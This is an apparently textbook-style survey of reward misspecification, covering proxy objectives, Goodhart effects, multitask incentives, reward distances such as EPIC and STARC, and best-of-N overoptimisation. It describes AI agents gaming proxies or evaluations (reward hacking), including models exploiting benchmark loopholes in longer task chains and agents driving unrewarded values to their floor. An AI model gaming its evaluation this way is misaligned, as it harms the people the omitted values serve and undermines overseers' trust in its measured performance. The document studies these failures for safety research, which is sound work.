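Under a second part of the theorem, the principal gets the best available answer if each agent will accept some loss to itself. By the formula, that loss can be as large as 1.35 for three agents, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is still about 0.79 for very many agents. These are large losses, and agents that optimise more closely may not behave as the theorem assumes.

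In tests with small open models, ALIGN answered 34.8 percent of a set of competition problems correctly, compared with 33.0 percent for the best alternative. On school-level problems, the figures were 64.3 and 62.8 percent. The first assumption held on about 90 percent of problems or more. The third was less secure, since one agent's preferences correlated positively with the principal's on only 66 percent of the school-level problems. The gains in accuracy are small, and they do not measure either price because the experiment did not search for the best and worst equilibria.

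Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) run such a search in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. In their market, language models bid for each user's prompt, and the highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt, and collects a reward based on the answer's quality. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its running cost. Models bid less than this value to keep some profit, so a prompt can go to a model that values it less than another bidder does. If one model values a prompt at 0.9 and bids 0.5, and another values it at 0.6 and bids 0.55, the second wins and 0.3 of welfare is lost.

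They report the price of anarchy as a fraction of the highest welfare, so 100 percent means no loss. The general guarantee for these auctions is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, which is a price of anarchy of about 1.6 in the form used here. Competition raises the guarantee to (1 − 1/e) + α/e if at least two bidders always value the prompt at α times the average top value or more. For α = 0.5, this is about 82 percent.

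Trivedi and colleagues then simulated a market of 110 models on more than 30,000 prompts. A typical equilibrium reached 99.2 percent of the highest welfare. To find a bad equilibrium, they had each bidder repeatedly choose the response that lowered welfare most while giving up at most 5 percent of its best possible profit. This method applies the search for a worst policy within a slack to many agents at once. The equilibrium it found still reached 98.8 percent of the highest welfare, but a worse one may exist because the method finds only approximate equilibria. Their theory guarantees at least 79.9 percent for this market.

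The welfare loss depends on whether the winner has close rivals. In a market with one strong general model and three weak specialised ones, the winner bid 29 percent below its value on average and the bad equilibrium lost 5.1 percent of welfare. In a similar market with two general models and two weak ones, the loss was 0.8 percent.

### Where the prices can mislead

Both prices have the weaknesses of any ratio of welfare. Suppose the two firms in the protocol game have other business worth a combined 10, regardless of what the agents do. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria then falls from 2.5 to 20/14, or about 1.4, while the additive price that Zhu and colleagues define stays at 6.

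Agents may also never reach an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou acknowledged that reaching one is not trivial without coordination, but defended equilibrium as an indicator of how uncooperative agents behave. Language models can depart from equilibrium for long periods. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studies sellers that let language models set their prices, and finds that pricing patterns can keep changing and need not match any stationary equilibrium. In one pattern, a model that can see its rival's past prices sets a high price, and a rival without that information learns to stay profitably just below it. The first model may then briefly cut its price to win customers, or return to the highest price allowed. The pattern depends on how each seller sets up its model, including what the model remembers and whether it sees rivals' prices. The price of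 anarchy and the price of stability would not reflect these differences, because they are computed from the game alone.

Both measures also assume that true welfare is known. Trivedi and colleagues report 99.2 percent efficiency, but they measure welfare as estimated accuracy minus running cost. If some models gave answers that passed the grading but served users badly, the auction would still send them prompts, and the reported efficiency would be just as high. Similarly, in the protocol game, a designer who measured welfare only by whether the data got through would value XX and YY equally and compute a price of anarchy of 1 over pure equilibria, even if the agents had settled on the protocol that leaves customers' data unencrypted.

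## When the objective leaves out things that matter

Designers who can't quantify true welfare can usually list things that matter but that the objective does not reward, such as the kitchen or the encryption of customers' data. Four facts about each omitted item help predict the loss: how much it matters, whether it competes with rewarded items for time or another resource, how low it can fall, and whether the agent has any reason besides the reward to provide it.

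### Tasks that compete for effort

Economists have long studied the same problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, and critics fear that teachers will give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teach what the tests cover.

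In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, how much the worker minds the work depends only on total hours, and people are content to work up to some limit, say eight hours a day. A worker on a fixed wage therefore works eight hours and is equally happy with any division of them between tasks. This tie is harmless because Holmstrom and Milgrom make the optimistic assumption that an indifferent worker follows the employer's wishes.

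A bonus for the measured task ends the worker's indifference between the two tasks. Moving an hour to the measured task raises the worker's pay without adding effort, so the worker spends no time on the unmeasured one, however small the bonus. Suppose a builder divides eight hours between careful work and speed, and the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. Four hours on each give √(4 × 4) = 4. With a bonus for speed, the builder spends all eight hours on speed, and the job is worth √(0 × 8) = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential in this way. They use the result to explain why home-remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time.

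The cleaning robot's tie changes in the same way. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot with time for every room loses nothing by cleaning the kitchen. But if it has only three hours, and the attic and bedroom earn more reward the longer it scrubs them, every minute in the kitchen lowers its score, so it has a strict incentive to stay out. A fixed wage has no easy equivalent here, because a constant reward produces useful work only from an agent that already tends to do it.

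Tasks can also support each other. When the worker's attitude to risk plays no part, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on the measured task reduces to

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If both values are 1 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If measured work instead makes the other task easier, so that d is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5. And if the unmeasured task is worth 3 and d is 0.5, the bonus is −0.5, so the employer should penalise the measured task even though it is useful.

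### A proxy on some of the attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply this reasoning to an AI agent that changes the state of the world. Their model has five parts:

- A state s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and people want more of each.
- True utility U(s), which plays the part of true welfare, rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the agent has used up the available resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
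- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy rises with each attribute in a chosen subset and does not depend on the others.

All three functions are continuous. The agent moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its highest value, or approaches it. Theorem 1 covers the case in which the agent settles at one state, and concludes that every omitted attribute is then at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

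1. Suppose the agent has settled at a state where some omitted attribute is above its floor.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and reduces C, which frees some of the resource.
3. The agent can spend the freed resource on a rewarded attribute, which raises the proxy.
4. The original state therefore did not maximise the proxy, so the agent would not have settled there.

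This argument holds however much people value the omitted attribute. The agent gives up a vital attribute as readily as a trivial one if doing so frees any resource. The theorem does not show that the result is bad, because the best level for an attribute of little value may be its minimum.

### How far welfare can fall

Theorem 2 concerns the size of the harm. Its condition is that, when the floors are ignored, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set for every utility level u. Here, a compact set is one that includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u.

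Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. Unlimited harm here means that for any such proxy, any omitted attribute and any level u, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that optimisation eventually reduces true utility to u or less.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy rewards only happiness, the outcome depends on the floor, which is the lowest value beauty can take.

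| Floor for beauty | Happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the second row and the third, the agent gives up 90 units of beauty for a gain in happiness too small to show in the table. The loss grows without bound as the floor drops, but for any given set of floors, true utility can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. A designer with a list of omissions should therefore ask how bad each item could get, because the harm from an untidy kitchen is limited and the harm from a leak of customers' data may not be.

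When the compactness condition fails, some proxies are harmless. In another of Neth's examples, feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy rewards y. If the floor for x is b, the agent lowers x to b and raises y to 5 − b, so true utility is 10 − b. A lower floor makes people better off here because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The compactness condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns per unit of resource, so that trades that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile.

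Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough. In the first example with a floor of 0, an agent that starts with 2 of each attribute raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, but one that starts with 3 of each lowers it from 6 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

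Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every state that maximises true utility has some omitted attribute above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that an agent that settles at the proxy's optimum misses the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

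### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and because users' attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. An attribute's square rises with the attribute only when the attribute is positive, so the example fits the model if no attribute can fall below 0.

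The best state has 5 of each attribute, since 4 × 5² = 100, and its utility is 20. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designer rewards their sum. The agent drives diversity and well-being to 0 and raises the other two to √50, or about 7.07 each. Utility is then 14.14, which is 5.86 less than in the best state. The same calculation works for any number of rewarded attributes.

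| Attributes in the proxy | Level of each | True utility | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 5.86 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.32 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Competition for attention has replaced the tie with a single bad state that maximises the two-attribute proxy, so the best-worst gap at zero slack is 0 and the whole loss is unrecoverable. With a slack of just 0.1, the worst acceptable state has a welfare of 14.04 but the best has 15.72, because giving up 0.1 of the proxy leaves room for about 0.84 each of diversity and well-being.

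Early optimisation can help. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If the agent raises the first pair equally and, once attention runs out, lowers the second pair equally, utility rises to 20 as all four reach 5. It then falls to 14.14, while the proxy rises throughout, from 4 to 14.14. In a different model, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information the designer can give about the true reward, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

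Minimal Balance holds in the recommender because the best state has 5 of everything. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. The highest possible utility with diversity at 0 is 17.32, so the condition holds for any starting state with a higher utility, and optimising the proxy from there is certain to do harm. The condition fails for the starting state with a utility of 16, but the agent still ends at 14.14, so Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. From a starting state with a utility of 10, the same proxy would leave people 4.14 better off.

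### Remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies, assuming that true utility and the constraint are smooth and have no local traps. The first is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the example, utility starts at 16. Diversity and well-being stay at 6 each while revenue and engagement rise to 3.74 each, which brings utility to 19.48. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent has to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has specified to it.

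The second remedy is for people to stop the agent or change its proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent can be wasteful, because it could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts. In that worst case, the best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises its score on the proxy.

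For an efficient agent, the designer should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resource it uses. In the recommender, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the designer should reward the scarcest attributes first. In the starting state worth 16, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.083 for diversity and well-being. The designer should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and must then stop the agent. Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement only near the current state, so the agent must not change the world faster than people can respond.

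The third remedy combines the other two. At each step, the designer rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant. The recommender reaches the optimum in four steps:

| Step | Attributes that change | True utility afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue and diversity, to 5.48 each | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being, to 4.47 each | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue and engagement, to 5 each | 19.95 |
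| 4 | Diversity and well-being, to 5 each | 20 |

Each step rewards only two attributes, but over the four steps the designer has to measure all of them. Neth points out that a designer who could do this, and who also knew every sensitivity, would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop when true utility starts to fall. The designer then only has to tell whether it is rising or falling, but even that is hard when harm appears late or has several causes.

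### Complete lists with the wrong weights

An objective that leaves nothing out can still lead to bad outcomes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade those attributes off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

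Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the attributes are bounded. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. With enough optimisation, some proxy of this kind is certain to push true utility to a level u or below if and only if some efficient state has a true utility of u or less.

In the recommender, the worst efficient states have 10 of one attribute and none of the others, so a proxy that includes all four attributes can bring utility down to 10. A simple weighted sum comes close. With a weight of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the others, the agent chooses about 10 of revenue and 0.1 of everything else, for a utility of 10.3. Leaving out two attributes and weighting the other two equally gives a higher utility, 14.14. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, but a designer should check the weights as well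 as the list of attributes.

### The distortion index

The agents in these models optimize only the proxy. A trained model may also have some tendency to do what its designer wants, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) includes this tendency. In the paper's model, quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides limited effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. True welfare is the weighted sum of quality across all N dimensions, where wᵢ is the true weight of dimension i.

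The agent behaves as if it maximised the same kind of sum with different weights, called effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it leaves out

Here rᵢ is the weight the evaluation gives to dimension i, and λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's true objective, drives behaviour. The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by the true weight.

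Every omitted dimension has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest of all. Wang and Huang prove that an omitted dimension never gets more effort than it would under the true weights. If it did, every other dimension would too, because their indices are at least as high, and total effort would exceed the budget.

Suppose there are two dimensions with true weights of 1 each, the budget is 1, quality is the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5. The evaluation rewards only the first dimension, at weight 1.

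1. The effective weights are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Since the true weights are 1, these are also the distortion indices.
2. At the agent's optimum, a little more effort brings the same effective gain on either dimension. With square roots, this makes effort proportional to the square of the effective weight, or 1 to 0.25.
3. Effort therefore splits 0.8 to 0.2, and welfare is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342.
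4. The ideal split is 0.5 to 0.5, with welfare of 1.414, so the loss is about 5 percent.

If effort is the square of quality, an effort budget of 100 is the same as the recommender's limit on attention, so we can add λ to the recommender, with revenue and engagement rewarded at weight 1. Utility is 20 at λ = 0, 18.97 at λ = 0.5, 15.48 at λ = 0.9 and 14.14 at λ = 1. An agent with even a modest inclination towards the true objective avoids much of the loss that Theorem 1 implies. λ is hard to know in advance, but Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

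They state that if all dimensions turn effort into quality in the same way, a higher index means more effort, but this also requires equal true weights. With true weights of 1 and 10 and everything else as before, the effective weights are 1 and 5 and the indices are 1 and 0.5. The first dimension has the higher index but gets only 3.8 percent of the effort, while the second gets 96.2 percent. In this example, the index does correctly rank effort relative to the ideal, since the first dimension gets 3.9 times its ideal amount and the second gets 0.97 times.

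They also treat an index of 1 as the dividing line between too much effort and too little. With true weights of 1 and 1 again, suppose the evaluation rewards the first dimension at only 0.8. Its index is 0.9, so they would predict too little effort, but it gets 76 percent of the budget instead of the ideal 50 percent. Whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Omitted dimensions all have the same index, whether they are worth 1 or 10, so the designer needs the true weights to tell which omission will reduce welfare most.

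In Wang and Huang's title, "equilibrium" refers to one agent's best choice within its budget, not to several agents responding to one another. The designer's evaluation stays fixed. They call the resulting distortion inevitable, but they prove only that some welfare is lost, and the amount can be small.

Their assumption about evaluation is also narrower than it looks, because a single overall score can reward every dimension correctly, as [1, 1, 1] does for the cleaning robot. They argue that such a score covers only one dimension, since it gives the agent only one number. But in the two-dimensional example, an overall score equal to true welfare leads the agent to split its effort equally, with no loss. Loss comes from what the score leaves out or weights wrongly.

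### Agents with more tools

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools such as search engines and code interpreters. With T tools, they assume at least one quality dimension for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, and that a constant fraction α of all pairs interact. The number of dimensions is then at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

They also assume that evaluating each dimension uses at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget. If the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it can cover falls towards zero. For example, suppose every pair of tools interacts and the budget allows five checks per tool. With ten tools, 50 checks cover 91 percent of the 55 dimensions. With a hundred tools, 500 checks cover 10 percent of the 5,050 dimensions.

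This conclusion depends on how the number of interactions grows with the number of tools. If each tool interacts with only four others, a hundred tools have 300 dimensions, 100 for the tools and 200 for their interactions, and 500 checks are more than enough. Wang and Huang rule out tools that never interact, since combining them would be pointless, but a large set in which each tool interacts with a few others also violates their assumption. The effort of checking may also grow differently, because one test of a finished task can check many interactions at once.

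They then conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with fixed coverage. This step assumes that distortion rises as coverage falls. They attribute that assumption to their first proposition, but the proposition shows only that some distortion exists. The loss does not follow this pattern in the square-root example with equal true weights, λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 1 on each covered dimension.

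| Share of dimensions covered | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 33 percent | 5.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent |

When the evaluation covers very little, nearly all the effort goes to omitted dimensions, and the agent divides it among them correctly. The loss becomes large if the designer keeps the total reward weight equal to the number of dimensions and concentrates it on the covered ones. At 1 percent coverage, the loss is about 80 percent, and it is 90 percent if the agent cares only about the evaluation (λ = 1). More tools may well make reward hacking worse, but that depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards what it covers, as well as on how much it leaves out.

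Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that includes a distortion index based on their work, but with a different formula. This index scores how poorly a set of test questions covers each dimension, so a high value marks a neglected dimension, whereas in Wang and Huang's version a low value does. To test whether the index predicts which quality gets worse, Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one quality deliberately left out and then training a language model on it, but has not yet run this experiment. The nearest evidence on agents comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), where models exploited loopholes more often in longer chains of tasks, but the set of tools stayed the same throughout.

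## What similarity between proxy and true reward guarantees

Designers can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot write down the true reward or list what the proxy omits. They can ask experts to score a sample of the system's behaviour, then compare those scores with the proxy's to estimate how close the two rewards are. Whether closeness limits the total loss depends on how it is measured.

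### The largest error anywhere

Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ by at most δ for every state and action. Then any policy's proxy and true returns differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Let π* be the policy with the highest true welfare, V, and let π be any policy whose proxy return is within ε of the highest.

1. J_proxy(π*) ≥ V − δ/(1 − γ), because the two returns of π* differ by at most that much.
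2. J_proxy(π) ≥ J_proxy(π*) − ε, because π is within ε of the highest proxy return.
3. J_true(π) ≥ J_proxy(π) − δ/(1 − γ), for the same reason as in step 1.

Combining the three gives

V − J_true(π) ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ) + ε

This bound holds for every reward-equivalent policy, including the worst, so it limits the total loss. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a slack of 0.5, the loss is at most 2.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so this is a strong guarantee.

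The bound is weak when the error is concentrated in one place. For the cleaning robot, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is wrong by 1 about the kitchen and right about everything else. Over three undiscounted steps the bound is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, although welfare only ranges from 0 to 3. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a tighter bound for any proxy. With M as the highest proxy return and the slack added, it simplifies to

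total loss ≤ (V − M) + ε + largest overestimate

The largest overestimate is the most by which any policy's proxy return exceeds its true return. The proxy [1, 1, 0] never overestimates the true return, so at zero slack the bound is 3 − 2 = 1, which equals the total loss. For the attic-only proxy, the bound is 3 − 1 = 2, which also equals the total loss.

Overestimates can therefore do more harm than underestimates. A proxy can underrate almost every good policy and do little harm as long as it scores one of them about right, but a single overrated policy can cause a large loss. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and that there is too little data to score most of them accurately. Some bad policies will then have inflated scores, and an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring policy is likely to pick one of these.

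### Average error on the training data

Designers usually know a learned reward's average error on a set of examples, but not its largest error. Suppose a language model gives a particular harmful answer one time in a million, and the proxy overrates that answer by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer adds less than a millionth to the average error and will almost certainly be missing from a test set of 10,000 answers, but a policy that maximises the proxy may give it every time.

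Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for a given data distribution, a low enough average error in a learned reward guarantees low regret. Regret is the true return that a policy loses compared with the best one. But for any fixed level of average error, some realistic data distributions allow a learned reward to reach that level and still have an optimal policy with high regret. They call this an error-regret mismatch, and they find similar problems when training penalises departures from the original model.

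If every combination of state and action makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of e means that the error at any one combination is at most e/p. The loss is then at most 2e/(p(1 − γ)) + ε. With p = 0.001, e = 0.00001 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2 + ε. With a million equally common combinations, e would have to be a thousand times smaller, 0.00000001, to give the same bound. No fixed e is small enough for every dataset, because p can always be smaller.

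The harm also depends on how hard the system optimises. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This can make any answer at most N times as likely, so the average error grows at most N-fold. The paper uses an adjustable error measure that ranges from the mean squared error to the square of the largest error. The mean squared error becomes less informative about the result as the designer plans to draw more answers.

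A three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this concrete.

| Answer | Share of the model's answers | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

When the model gives two different answers, the proxy prefers the better one 92 percent of the time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) warns that accuracy of this kind can fail to reveal how a reward will behave under optimisation, and here it does fail. The third answer has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true value, so keeping the top-scoring answer has these results:

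| Answers drawn | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Four draws are best. From 19 draws onwards, people would be better off with a single unselected answer.

### Changes that leave the ordering intact

A large difference between two rewards need not matter either. Doubling a reward changes every number and no preference. At the other extreme, a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore start from an earlier theorem about rewards that may also depend on the next state. In a given environment, two such rewards order all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

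- Rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- Redistribution over next states changes how the reward depends on an action's outcome but keeps its average over outcomes the same.

For potential shaping, suppose Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. A robot that enters the kitchen gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 in shaping reward on that step. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If it stays forever, it loses 1 on every step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. The total shaping reward is therefore −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

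As an example of redistribution, suppose scrubbing gets the floor clean half the time. A reward of 1 for scrubbing then has the same average as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure. If a better brush raises the success rate to 80 percent, the averages become 1 and 1.6, so the two rewards are no longer equivalent.

The slack, ε, has to scale with the reward. If a designer doubles the reward but leaves ε at 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.2, fewer policies count as equivalent.

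### The EPIC and STARC distances

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted to compare rewards without training a policy on each, because training can hide errors in the learned reward. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. The agent still goes to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

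Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. This cancels any potential shaping.
2. Compute the correlation ρ (rho) between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

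Rewards that differ only by shaping and rescaling have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the proxy has regret of at most 16K × ‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. At every time step, no transition may be more than K times as likely under the optimal policies as in the chosen distribution. With ten states, two actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 200. For γ = 0.9 and a reward of size 1, the bound is then 32,000 times the distance. Regret therefore vanishes as the distance shrinks to zero, but at a distance of 0.1 the bound is too loose to be useful. However, it also covers environments the designer has not seen, because the EPIC distance doesn't depend on the transition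 probabilities.

*STARC* (Skalse and colleagues) objects that the bound compares regret with the size of the reward. A reward can contain huge numbers while the best and worst policies differ very little in expected return, so a loss equal to that whole difference would look small. The paper's STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) remove redistribution as well as shaping, divide each reward by its size, and measure the distance between the resulting rewards. One way to remove both redistribution and shaping is to fix any policy and replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s), where V(s) here is the fixed policy's expected return from state s.

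The guarantee has an upper and a lower half. Let d be the STARC distance between the true and proxy rewards, and let the range be the highest true return minus the lowest. For a given environment and metric, there are positive constants U and L, the same for all pairs of rewards, such that:

- If J_proxy(π₂) ≥ J_proxy(π₁), then J_true(π₁) − J_true(π₂) ≤ U × range × d.
- For some two policies with J_proxy(π₂) ≥ J_proxy(π₁), J_true(π₁) − J_true(π₂) ≥ L × range × d.

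So a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically. If π₁ is the policy with the highest true welfare and π₂ is any policy that maximises the proxy, the total loss at zero slack is at most a fraction U × d of the range. Slack adds at most ε divided by the range of proxy returns to this fraction, because we can mix π₁ with the lowest-scoring policy until the mixture's proxy return is no higher than that of π₂.

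The regret in this guarantee covers every pair of policies, including pairs far from the optimum, so it can exceed the total loss. The table shows the difference for the cleaning robot, using the angle between the two rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies this angle as a STARC metric once one removes the parts of each reward that no policy can affect. Regret and loss are fractions of the range, and the robot may act at random.

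| Proxy | Angle to [1, 1, 1] | Worst regret over all pairs | Total loss at zero slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 2] | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 0.01] | 34.9° | 0.33 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 0] | 35.3° | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| [1, 0, 0] | 54.7° | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| [1, 1, −1] | 70.5° | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The angle barely distinguishes the proxy [1, 1, 0.01] from [1, 1, 0], although at zero slack the first loses nothing and the second loses a third of the range. In practice the angle is the better guide here, because a slack of 0.01 is enough to give both proxies the same worst value.

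Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 distance measures track regret on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric, and 0.873 for STARC with a different norm. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimates ranked five rewards correctly, but the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. Such estimates can therefore help rank candidate proxies, but they cannot certify that a proxy is close to the true reward.

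STARC metrics also rely on value functions, which take much more computation than the sampling that EPIC needs (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have since used these metrics to study how much a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the reward that a system infers from that behaviour.

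Both distances require some access to the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a designer build one careful stand-in from a large set of human judgements and compare every later proxy with it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a proxy is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward.

### When further optimisation starts to hurt

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means true welfare rises at first as training improves the proxy, then falls. Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically.

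Suppose a robot spends each hour cleaning the attic, cleaning the kitchen or waiting. These activities are worth 1, 2 and 0 to the household, but the proxy rewards them 2, 1 and 0. The robot starts by choosing at random, so it spends a third of its time on each.

| Stage of training | Attic | Kitchen | Waiting | Proxy per hour | True welfare per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
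| No waiting left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Replacing waiting with attic work raises the proxy fastest, and it also helps the household. Once no waiting is left, the policy has reached the edge of the region of possible occupancy measures. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along the edge, replacing kitchen work with attic work, which hurts the household. Training changes direction each time it meets a new edge, and true welfare may then start to fall. This is more likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is large. It also becomes more likely as training continues, because each new direction raises the proxy more slowly.

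Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such falls occur in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew a random true reward, made ten proxies at increasing distances from it, and varied how strongly the agent optimised each proxy. True welfare rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases. The rate may differ for real systems, because their rewards are designed rather than random. The figure also excludes losses that involve no fall. For example, under [1, 1, 0], a robot that starts by cleaning each room half the time raises welfare from 1.5 to 2.5 and stays there, still short of 3.

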